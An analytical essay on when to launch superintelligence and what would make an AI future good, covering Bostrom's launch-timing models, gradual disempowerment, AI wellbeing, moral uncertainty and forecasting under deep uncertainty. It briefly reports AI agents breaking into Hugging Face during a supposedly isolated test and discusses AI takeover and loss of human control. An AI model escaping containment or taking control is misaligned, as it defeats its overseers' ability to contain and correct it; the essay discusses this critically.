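Discounting means giving less weight to a benefit because it comes later. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% as much as a year of life now. Discounting at that rate removes most of the value of a 1,400-year life and lowers the threshold for launching now, rather than never, from 97% to 44%. Jones's thresholds for longer life were far lower than 97% partly because he also discounted the future and partly because he considered only a doubling of life expectancy.

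Discounting usually lengthens the best wait, since it reduces the value of life after the launch but hardly changes the loss from dying soon. But if life after the launch would be much better, discounting can shorten the wait by making people impatient for the improvement. In the table's example, if that life is ten times as good, the best wait is about eight years without discounting and about five months with it. With a 3% discount rate and safety improving by 5% a year, however, even an infinitely good life would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below about 52%. At a higher risk, a short wait is better because it raises the chance of ever enjoying that life.

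A person may well care less about her own distant future than about next year, but discounting other people's futures in the same way is much harder to defend. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today would be worse than the deaths of eight billion people a thousand years from now. That is why utilitarians commonly reject discounting when they judge what is good for everyone, and why discounting fits better in a model of what existing people want for themselves.

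### Extra years, age and poverty

An extra year may matter more to someone who would otherwise die at 30 than to someone who would otherwise live to 1,390. Bostrom allows for this with a utility function, based on health economics surveys, in which each further year adds a little less value. This raises the best wait in the table from 5.7 years to about nine. But the decline in value is quite mild. A person with 40 years left who followed the function would accept a coin toss between immediate death and 102 more years. He concedes that few people would risk death on a coin toss to double their remaining lifespan, and many would probably refuse the toss for 102 years as well.

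Averages also hide disagreements between people about when to launch. By the basic formula, a woman of 80 with eight years left should want to launch immediately at a 50% risk, because she is unlikely to be alive when it is safer. A man of 20 with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years. The true figure is probably higher, since his risk of dying will stay low for decades. People who are poor, ill or unhappy have less to lose and more to gain, so they too should prefer an earlier date.

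Many people think that society should give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this brings the best date forward, since the worst off include the old and sick, who have little time left. He also finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

He considers what he calls the "full cup" view, which would favour a later date. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but years beyond that add little. On this view, the young would have much to lose from an early launch and the old would have little to gain. He replies that old age looks unattractive now because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, in which over two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in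 exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have, but it hardly shows that they would value another thousand years.

### Fast to capability, then a pause

Safety research may progress unevenly. Until someone builds a system capable of superintelligence, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess what will carry over. Once such a system exists, they could study it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects very fast progress for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then much slower progress as the easier problems run out.

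On these assumptions the best plan is usually to pause for a few months to a few years between building the system and releasing it. It can even make sense to build the system faster so that the pause, when work is more productive, starts sooner. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AI that falls just short of superintelligence makes the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, the pause should be shorter. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, that is a further reason to pause, and the length of the pause should depend on the results.

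The plan depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that researchers can study such a system without effectively releasing it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be taking an isolated test, and a superintelligent system would be much harder to contain. The other is that a company that has raced to build the system will then stop. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using up its lead to work on safety, but he notes that leads are now only a few months long. He also lists many ways an imposed pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into military or secret programmes or becoming a permanent ban. For such reasons, he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

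### Children and the human world

Haggstrom objects that the models measure people's well-being but leave out most of what they want. He cares about future generations, as many people do. A mother may want her children to have children, and a composer may want people to play his music after his death. People alive now have these wishes, so even someone who thinks only existing people matter has reason to count them.

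Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, but he expects its effects on when they would want AI launched to roughly cancel out. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. That may be right for relatives who are already alive, but it leaves out the wish for humanity to continue, which no opposing wish offsets.

A small concern of this kind changes the results a lot. In the example with a 50% starting risk, people willing to give up a tenth of their 774 expected years for those who come later could wait about 22 years instead of nearly nine, which would cut the risk at launch from 32% to 16%. So a person can want a much safer launch than the model's best date would give without accepting the whole impersonal argument, with its 10³⁸ lives.

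Bostrom remarks in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die, which allows another test of the simple model. In that model, as in Jones's, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 97% of people. But in the second case hundreds of millions would survive and could rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99%. If he is right, the model leaves out something important about extinction.

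Most people would also find it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom has replied that deliberately killing people is different from letting technology advance, and that such killing would leave some people with vastly more than others. Both distinctions are fair, but the model includes neither.

### Would people take the risk?

Haggstrom suggests asking an ordinary person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doubts she would accept 95%, 20% or even 1%, and expects most people would find the question absurd. He offers no survey, and people often answer badly when a question is so far from their experience. But it would be odd to tell them they are wrong about their own interests and then take the risk on their behalf without their consent.

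Bostrom answers such criticism by saying that the 97% figure is only the level of risk below which launching raises life expectancy under the model's assumptions. It doesn't show that such a risk is acceptable, and he built the later models because the first leaves out so much. He has also said that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complex ethics, and that it is worth studying separately.

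That answers the charge that Bostrom recommends a 97% risk. Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom published this half of the analysis first and left the impersonal half for later, when policymakers may already have acted on what they read. The paper states its limits clearly, but its opening comparison with surgery is much easier to remember, and a reader who knows only that comparison could easily take it for an overall verdict.

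### Longer life without superintelligence

The 97% threshold also assumes that without superintelligence people will have 40 years left and no more. But ordinary research, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, might slow aging too. Suppose there is a one in five chance that it gives today's people the same 1,400 years. Life expectancy without superintelligence is then

0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 1,400 = 312 years,

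and the threshold falls to 1 − 312/1,400, or 78%. If the chance is one in two, the threshold is 49%.

A breakthrough of this kind would affect the best launch date even before it arrived. Bostrom gives the example of people who become confident that aging will slow by 90% within five years. Most of them could then expect to be alive in 50 years, so it might make sense to delay the launch until then and use the time to make superintelligence safe. For existing people, the wait would carry no more risk of death than a ten-year wait does today. Bostrom models what happens if death rates fall in this way but doesn't estimate how likely that is. His case for an early launch depends heavily on that probability, because a better chance of long life by other means gives people alive now less reason to gamble on superintelligence.

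## What would make a future with advanced AI good

Bostrom's formula for the acceptable risk of launching advanced AI depends on how good life would be after a successful launch. He tries doubling that quality of life, but the formula doesn't define what would make a life twice as good. People who agree on every fact about a future can still disagree about how good it would be.

In a future that most people would count as a success, a woman named Ines is 60, will live to 150 in good health, and enjoys nearly every day. She has friends, a garden and as much money as she can use. She has never had a job, because AI systems do all the work. They also set taxes, run hospitals and draft laws, which parliament passes unchanged.

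Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life good for the person who lives it. Hedonists count only pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Preference theorists count whether people get what they want. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and self-government, which they think benefit even people who don't enjoy or want them.

| Feature of Ines's life | Pleasure | Preferences | List of goods |
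|---|---|---|---|
| Long, healthy, pleasant life | Very good | Good if she wants it | Good |
| No need for human work | Good unless it bores her | Bad if she wants others to need her | Bad for achievement |
| AI makes the main decisions | Good if it decides well | Depends on whether she wants a say | Bad for self-government |

These accounts rarely conflict today. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, points out that money, health and education usually improve a life on all three. A civilisation that could design new kinds of minds might have to choose between the accounts. It could fill the world with "happiness machines" that feel bliss and do nothing else. A list theorist would think this future had lost almost everything of value, while a hedonist might think a world of striving, friendship and art wasted resources that could have run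 more of these machines.

The choice of account also changes the acceptable risk. In Bostrom's now-or-never model, raising life expectancy from 40 years to 60 justifies a risk of up to 33% if life stays as good as before. For a list theorist who thinks a year of Ines's life is worth only 80% of a year now, the threshold is

1 − 40 / (60 × 0.8) = 17%.

If she puts it at two-thirds, the extra 20 years don't justify any risk at all.

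### Purpose when AI can do everything

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for in a "solved world", where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom thinks the loss of jobs is the easier part. People without jobs could still get fit or learn Italian, and a culture that taught them to enjoy sport, art, nature and conversation could help them fill their time well. "Deep redundancy" would set in when those efforts became pointless too, because tiny robots could exercise people's muscles while they slept and AI could write Italian directly into their brains.

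Dietz (2023), in *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?*, describes more exactly what she would be missing. He defines a contribution as an achievement that makes the world better than it would otherwise have been. Someone who helps his nephew with homework hasn't made one if the boy would have finished just as quickly alone. In Dietz's version of the Greek myth, the gods finally let Sisyphus's boulder stay at the top of the hill, where it will become part of a temple. But they also send Heracles, who could easily push it up himself. Sisyphus can now produce something valuable, but his work still makes no difference, and advanced AI could put everyone in his position.

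People could keep AI out of some kinds of work, for instance by banning it from medical research so that human scientists could find the cures. Dietz thinks this kind of solution is misguided, because patients would have to stay ill for longer so that the scientists could feel useful.

Bostrom gives his own answer in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024). He starts with pleasure, and thinks people who look down on it might change their minds if they tried what future technology could offer. (They might, but someone who takes a drug and then wants nothing else is a poor judge of whether she should have taken it.) He adds the experience of beauty and understanding, and then "artificial purpose", which people already get from games. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to each hole, but she has adopted a goal that rules this out.

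Some purposes would remain even without such rules. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech. The couple may be disappointed by even a very good speech if an AI wrote it, because they wanted their friend's own thoughts. Traditions can work the same way, since a family wouldn't be keeping up its rituals if robots performed them. Bostrom also expects people to notice subtler reasons for acting, such as honouring their ancestors, that urgent needs now obscure.

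The wedding speech passes Dietz's test because the couple would be worse off without it. I think this is the best part of Bostrom's answer, though it helps a friend or a daughter more than a scientist who wanted to cure a disease. It also depends on people continuing to want things from one another. A friend of Greenberg's would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but he wonders whether that will be true next year.

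Games may not be enough for those who miss being useful. Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) argues that a life of play need not be meaningless. His *Automation and Utopia* (2019) argues that most people would be better off without their jobs, but warns that automating life more generally would undermine achievement. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Work, Play, Reality* objects that hopes for a virtual utopia of games assume that games are valuable mainly as achievements. If people value games mainly as play, a harder game doesn't replace what they got from work.

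The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must produce something of value, which Ines's life hardly does. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough for her to love and appreciate the good things around her. He also suggests that great pleasure and beauty could make up for some loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against one another, and without that nobody can tell whether the exchange is worth it. It obviously would be for the parents of a child with leukaemia, but that is much less obvious for a healthy surgeon who loves her job.

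### Losing control by small steps

Ministers and voters in Ines's country found, one decision after another, that AI did better than they did. Nobody seized power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a process could leave people permanently unable to steer their own societies, even if no AI ever planned a takeover.

Governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also depend on human workers, officials and soldiers, so they have to keep those people reasonably content. If AI takes over these roles, they will no longer have that reason to keep people content, and votes and purchases may lose their influence too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Kulveit and colleagues' account of this process. In their account, people lose their jobs and their part in business decisions, AI-made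 content comes to dominate culture, and the state becomes efficient but no longer answers to citizens.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their wages and still have economic power, because they would still own the companies and the computers. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. People would also keep shaping culture as its main consumers. The more likely danger is that a few owners and officials end up with all the power. It is hard to see how a handful of leaders with honest superintelligent advisers would all let themselves lose control. The essay's rough guess is that if AI is aligned, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

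The point about ownership holds only while a state enforces people's rights to their shares and savings, and this state would no longer need those people for anything. An AI that faithfully does what its developer wants may also serve a company or a ministry whose aims differ from those of the people it affects. Ines, who owns no shares, would not be reassured by a guess that the real danger is concentration of power.

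Jedlička objects that these scenarios leave out resistance. They include many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that slow the decline, as if people would lose power without organising against it. There are historical precedents for such resistance, but many successful movements relied on strikes, which are useless once nobody needs the strikers' labour. Resistance would probably have to come early, when people could still mistake each step towards losing power for a convenience.

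People may be wrong to resist handing control to AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* compares humans in charge of a world with aligned superintelligence to a ten-year-old making big decisions. A hedonist can accept this comparison if the AI governs better, and would worry about losing control only because the AI might later govern worse. A list theorist who values self-government thinks people have lost something even if every decision is excellent, though she may accept that loss to end most disease. The two could agree to put AI in charge of medicine but disagree about putting it in charge of the law.

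### How far short a good future could fall

MacAskill argues that futures like this one, and even much better ones, may achieve only a small part of what is possible. He divides the value of the future into the probability of surviving this century and the value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best feasible one. By survival he means avoiding a near-total loss of value, whether through extinction or an AI takeover. For illustration, he puts the first number at 80% and the second at 10%, which he says are close to his own views. Making survival certain would then add

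0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%,

or 36 times as much. Just raising the second number from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" to show how a happy world could score so low. In it, a hundred billion people live freely and happily, war has ended, and nature has recovered. Such a society might still mistreat its digital minds, ban the most valuable experiences, or stay tiny when it could have filled galaxies. They suggest that the value of a future may be more like a product of many factors than a sum, so that one very low score makes the overall value low. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. Similarly, severe depression can make a person's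 life go badly even when everything else in it goes well.

If five factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their expected product is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The independence assumption matters a lot. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also be better at sharing out resources. If all five factors were always equal, the expected product would be 1/6, or about 17%. The model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, as *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, because two of them would multiply to give a positive value, and the future would count as good.

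The 10% figure is also a stronger claim than it looks. Moorhouse and MacAskill define value using gambles, following von Neumann and Morgenstern, so a future worth 10% is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Many people would find it absurd to give up the common-sense utopia for that gamble, which means they must value the utopia at more than 10%. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitive, and add that thinking a gamble is better doesn't make it right to take it on other people's behalf. But they argue that it is surprisingly hard to state a plausible moral view on which most good futures are close to the best. For instance, someone who values every happy life equally must think that a society confined to one solar system misses nearly all the value it could have achieved.

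In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader compares society to a ship and asks why its crew should steer for a tiny island they will probably miss instead of improving the ship and looking for better waters. Moorhouse answers that both aims will mostly require the same actions, such as preventing a few people from taking all the power. He also warns against basing our mood on how close a future comes to the best one, because a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could contain far more joy and freedom than the world does now.

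MacAskill's own main doubt, and a serious one, is whether anyone can do much to improve the quality of the distant future. Suppose a year's work could either cut the risk to survival by a tenth or raise the value of surviving futures by only a thousandth of the possible improvement. Even on his own numbers, the first would add 0.2% of the best feasible value and the second 0.072%, so working on survival would be the better choice.

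### AI workers and AI successors

The description of Ines's world left out the AI systems, which make up most of its workers. If they can be well or badly off, nobody can judge how good that world is without knowing how they are doing.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing language agents may already have wellbeing. These systems combine a language model with files that record observations, goals and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, researchers gave one such agent the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do, and worked their answers into its plans. On many theories, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By that standard, the agent wanted a party. If satisfying a desire is good for whoever has it, the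 party was good for the agent, even if the agent felt nothing.

A hedonist would disagree, because without feelings there is no pleasure or pain. A desire that a programmer can create by typing a sentence into a file is also suspicious. If such desires count fully, the easiest way to improve the world may be to run billions of agents that want only to see the number 7, and then show it to them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim only that people should take the possibility seriously while it remains uncertain.

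Even a small credence can matter when the numbers are large. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, which makes 1,000 billion in all, and a trillion AI systems work for them. Someone has a credence of 0.1 that these systems have welfare, and thinks that if they do, each has a welfare of −5. Their expected welfare is

0.1 × 1,000 billion × (−5) = −500 billion,

which cancels half of the human total. If their work is mildly pleasant instead, at +5 each, they add half as much again.

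Giving AI systems rights could create a different problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if digital beings could vote and multiplied faster than people, they would soon decide every election. Some people would consider this a disaster no matter how well the digital majority governed. Moorhouse uses the term "humanity forever" for the view that a great future must keep recognisably human values, and contrasts it with Dan Faggella's "worthy successor" idea that the best futures may belong to beings very unlike us.

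*Better Futures* leans towards the second view in its definitions, since it doesn't count the end of humanity as extinction if a morally valuable successor takes over. That hides an important difference in how the successor might take over. If AI killed all eight billion of us and then flourished, its later happiness would do nothing for the people it killed. If people chose over many centuries to have fewer children and left the world to AI systems they admired, nobody need have lost anything except the hope that humanity would continue. Such a handover could be part of a good future, but only if the successors' lives were worth something. A galaxy full of machines with no experiences would be worthless to a hedonist, and nobody yet knows how to rule out that outcome.

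### Today's values or tomorrow's

Ines might find this worry about her life patronising. She has never wanted a career, and she sees elections as an outdated custom, much as people now see duels.

Neither her approval nor today's disapproval is decisive. Technology helped to produce her approval, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people could one day engineer their own preferences, or their children's, to be satisfied with mediocre lives. Today's disapproval may be mistaken too. Most past societies accepted slavery or the subjugation of women, often without seeing anything wrong, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if moral progress had just finished. Bostrom makes a similar point about AI companions. Most people's first reaction is that time with real people is better, but he wonders whether a generation that grew up with such companions would see this as a hang-up of the old.

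It seems more sensible to ask how the values changed. If Ines's grandparents tried both governing themselves and being governed by AI, heard the arguments for each, and could have gone back, their verdict deserves some weight. But if the systems that govern Ines also chose her schoolbooks and entertainment, her contentment is weak evidence that the arrangement is good.

MacAskill's ideal of "viatopia" applies this to a whole society. It is a state in which many moral views can flourish, existential risk is very low, and people make major decisions after careful reflection, so that they can reach a good future without knowing in advance what it looks like. The ideal isn't neutral, however. A religious conservative who thinks the loss of faith is the catastrophe to avoid may not want open-ended reflection, since it could lead people to lose their faith.

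### Acting on several moral views at once

Someone who can't decide between these accounts is morally uncertain. She can divide her credence among moral views, much as a forecaster divides it among outcomes. Suppose she must choose whether to hand her country's government to a capable, aligned AI or keep it in human hands. For simplicity, we can assume she treats each account of a good life as a complete moral view and scores both options under each one.

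| Moral view | Credence | Hand over | Keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 0.5 | 100 | 60 |
| Preferences | 0.3 | 70 | 60 |
| List of goods | 0.2 | −100 | 80 |

One rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view favours it. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, explains that the rule treats moral uncertainty in the way that expected value treats uncertainty about facts. Handing over scores

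0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × (−100) = 51,

and keeping control scores

0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 64.

She should keep control because much more is at stake if the third view is right, even though she has a credence of 0.8 in views that favour handing it over.

She could instead imagine a moral parliament, in which each view has seats in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be right. In a simple vote, handing over wins by 80 seats to 20. But the members can also bargain, and in the version that Bostrom developed with the philosopher Toby Ord, they bargain as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes. The majority then has a reason to make concessions, since it can't count on winning. The list theorists might accept AI control of hospitals and taxes in return for keeping the courts and lawmaking in human hands. This compromise is probably better than either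 original option, though it is hard to be sure what the imagined members would agree to.

The first rule requires all the scores to use the same unit, and it is unclear where that unit comes from. A hedonist can compare one pleasure with another, and a list theorist can compare self-government with health, but neither view provides a way to convert its scores into the other's. If the list theorist's scores were half as large, at −50 and 40, handing over control would score 61 and keeping it 56. The recommendation would reverse, even though supporters of the three views would notice no change in them.

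One fix is to rescale the scores so that every view has the same gap between its best and worst options. With only two options, this gives the same result as the simple vote, so it also discards any information about which view has more at stake.

Without a limit of this kind, the rule can become fanatical, as Baker discusses, and let a tiny credence in an extreme view dominate everything else. If she added a credence of 0.001 in a view on which handing over government is a sin with a score of −1,000,000, that view would take 1,000 points off the option and outweigh all the other views, though it would have only one seat in a parliament of a thousand.

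## How uncertainty about AI's abilities should move hope and fear

The choice about handing over a government assumed that the AI was capable, but nobody knows how capable AI will become, or how soon. When a new model does something surprising, hopeful people tend to grow more excited and fearful people more alarmed. Both reactions can be reasonable, because greater ability increases both the good and the harm AI could do.

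### More ability raises both stakes

*Wizards and prophets of AI*, an essay on the Progress Forum website, suggests that the more someone trusts humans to overcome any challenge, the more she should worry about something non-human gaining the same power. Intelligence has let humans beat famine, wild animals and bacteria, but none of these could plan a response, as an AI with aims of its own could. Conversely, someone who fears AI's abilities also has reason for hope, since the biological skill that could start a plague could also cure diseases.

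An AI's abilities don't cause harm or benefit by themselves, though. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks. A model's ability to design a virus causes harm only if someone gets past its safeguards, makes the virus and releases it. They want developers to set out each such chain of events and estimate how likely and how harmful it is. Similarly, a cure must go through trials, manufacturing and hospitals before it helps patients.

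Public debate often confuses how capable people think AI is with how favourably they view it. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts claims about AI by valence (roughly, whether they are favourable), effectiveness and trajectory. Someone who promises paradise and someone who predicts extinction can agree about how effective AI will be.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, AI reaches a low, high or extreme level of ability. If all goes well, it brings the gain shown in the table. A catastrophe wipes out that gain and causes a loss of 1,000.

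| Level of ability | Credence | Gain | Risk of catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| High | 30% | 10 | 1% | −0.1 |
| Extreme | 10% | 100 | 10% | −10 |

The extreme level, for instance, is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. Weighting each level by its credence gives

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.43.

Now suppose that a run of impressive results persuades the forecaster to move 20 percentage points of credence from the low level to the extreme one. The total falls to −2.63. But if she had put the risk at the extreme level at 5%, that level would be worth +45, and the same results would have raised her total from +5.07 to +13.87. The extreme level is better than the low one when

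100 − 1,100 × p > 1,

which means that the risk p must be below 9%. A forecaster who knows only that AI will be more capable than she thought can't tell whether the news is good or bad.

Her hope and her fear can both reasonably grow while her overall verdict hardly changes. With the risk at 10%, the results raise her expected gains from 12.57 to 30.37 and her expected losses from 13 to 33. Both more than double, but the difference between them changes by only 2.2.

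The example assumes that risk rises with ability. Risk might instead peak and then fall, if the most capable AI could do safety research that weaker AI couldn't. That would be a good reason for optimism about extreme ability, but the claim that risk is lower at that level needs its own evidence.

### When nobody knows the odds

A woman is about to draw a ball from an urn. If she knows it holds 50 red and 50 black balls, she knows the probability of drawing red. If she knows only that each of the 100 balls is red or black, she can list the possible outcomes but has no basis for saying how likely each one is. If nobody has ever looked inside, the urn might contain something she hasn't thought of.

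Knightian uncertainty means knowing the possible outcomes but not how likely they are. The economist Frank Knight described it in 1921. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI is more like a case where we may not know all the possible outcomes. When regulators assess a new drug, they mostly know which organs it could damage and what the damage would look like, and they need to find out how often it happens. Nobody has a comparable list for AI. The term "deep uncertainty" covers both kinds of case.

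Some of this uncertainty will probably last. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI has a short history, that outside researchers often can't examine the models, and that even developers can't fully explain how the systems they train work. An engineer can use a bridge's design to predict how it will behave, but watching a model in a laboratory gives much less assurance about how it will behave elsewhere.

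A set of probabilities, instead of a single figure, can represent uncertainty about the odds. For the urn with an unknown mixture, the set runs from 0 to 1. If the woman draws 20 balls, putting each one back, and ten are red, this evidence lets her drop the values near 0 and 1 without having to settle on a single probability.

Suppose the forecaster's evidence about AI allows any risk from 2% to 20% at the extreme level. Her total in the invented example is then between −11.43 and +8.37. After she moves the 20 points of credence, it is between −35.63 and +23.77. The range has widened in both directions, so the impressive results give her no reason to favour either attitude.

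A set doesn't always prevent a conclusion. If the evidence allowed only risks between 2% and 8%, every value in the set would be below the 9% break-even point, and she could welcome the news without knowing which value was right. Critics can fairly ask where the ends of the range come from, since 2% and 20% are about as hard to justify as a single 11%. But a single figure would have decided the matter on precision she doesn't have. (Rules for acting on a set differ mainly in how much weight they give its worst member.)

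Carpenter and colleagues borrow a method from terrorism insurance to deal with outcomes that nobody has listed. In 2024 the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified 100 pounds of TNT, the amount of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind. Carpenter and colleagues want one team to describe imaginary AI catastrophes in this much detail and an independent team of underwriters to estimate how likely and how costly each would be; the two teams would then repeat the process.

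Their reason is that records of past disasters leave out those that haven't happened yet. A kind of accident that happens once in 50 years on average and costs $500 billion has an expected cost of $10 billion a year, but there is an 82% chance that ten years of records contain no example of it. Anyone who estimated the risk from those records alone would probably put it at zero.

Vivid stories can also make unlikely events feel likely, so the underwriters need to be independent. Carpenter and colleagues think the underwriters would sometimes reduce pessimism by giving an implausible story a low probability. The method makes the list longer, but no team can be sure it has imagined everything.

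### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In spring 2023 two bloggers disagreed about what such ignorance implies. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that when the printing press and fossil fuels arrived, no one had much idea of the changes they would bring. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, reprinted from his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen (2023) recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely. He distrusts people who argue themselves into fear of AI. He thinks they become more pessimistic the longer they talk, because destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together.

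Cowen expects critics to ask whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. American dominance and slow technological change have made the world unusually stable for most living Americans, and he thinks both are ending. He argues that people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, so they may as well get something in return.

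In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander says it is a fallacy to argue that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would be reassured by having no idea what would happen next.

Alexander then looks for a better argument in Cowen's essay and considers three. One is that humanity should assume the risk is low because earlier inventions never wiped it out. Alexander responds that a more intelligent species has succeeded its predecessor about a dozen times, and the predecessor has died out each time. Nobody knows whether the successors always caused the extinctions, but the example still shows that people need to defend their choice of comparison before using it.

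As with Hanson's bad scenarios, counting harmless ones doesn't measure probability. Extinction doesn't have a 1% chance just because it is one of a hundred possibilities. The aliens might be traders, missionaries or scientists, and anyone can make the danger look as small as they like by inventing more harmless stories.

The last argument is that a danger nobody has proved should count as zero. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, although nobody had yet studied whether it did.

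Alexander is right about all three but wrong about what total uncertainty implies. He thinks that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That rule would give 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change little". These add up to 150%, even though no two of them can be true together. So the 50% depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, much as the 1% did. The full range of probabilities from 0 to 1 describes total ignorance better. Alexander's own estimate of a 33% chance that AI will cause extinction doesn't rest on this rule, since he says it comes from long thought about the subject.

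Cowen is right that people predict the long-run effects of technologies badly and that a detailed story of doom can create a false sense of foresight. His point about the plane is also fair, because we should compare AI with the future people would otherwise get. But his agnosticism is one-sided, because he says nobody can foresee this future and still predicts that the good will "considerably outweigh the bad".

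Cowen also accepts that short-term prediction is possible, if imperfect. An engineer can warn that a reactor design may melt down without foreseeing the next century of energy policy. Predicting whether next year's model will obey its developers is much more like the engineer's problem than like predicting what printing would do to Europe. Cowen has funded work on alignment, which would make little sense if nobody could say anything useful about such dangers.

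*My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (May 2023) argues that worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state power over a risk that is far from certain. Worriers do owe people a case, particularly if they want to restrict what others may do, but so does anyone who wants to go ahead because extinction is a "distant possibility". In the invented example, extreme ability is well worth having at a 5% risk and worse than nothing at a 10% risk, yet people could call either risk distant.

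Someone who concludes that AI will probably kill us because nobody can show that it is safe makes the same mistake as someone who concludes from ignorance that it will be fine. Moving the range of probabilities towards either end requires evidence about how AI works and how people will use it.

### Normal technology or superintelligence

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered an alternative to predictions of utopia and doom in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They argue that a technology changes society only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, which can take decades, as it did when factories reorganised around electric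 motors. They say adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, taking account of much stronger models. They sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to that transformation. Many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to slow AI down because they too expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Other people take only the obstacles seriously and treat existing institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously and have founded a research organisation to do so.

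Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon, and others reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept that reply but ask what could make trials faster, such as more testing by computer simulation. They cite Amodei's forecast of compressed progress as typical of people who ignore obstacles, which is a little unfair because his estimate for biology allowed for slow experiments.

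Others expect superintelligence within a few years. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that AI agents smarter than any living human may exist within a couple of years, and that humanity may not survive the transition. Dario Amodei estimates that "powerful AI" is one or two years away, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. The article objects that the gradual regulation he prefers would be too slow on his own timetable.

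Many of these forecasts rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but doubt the usual evidence for it, because most tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers.

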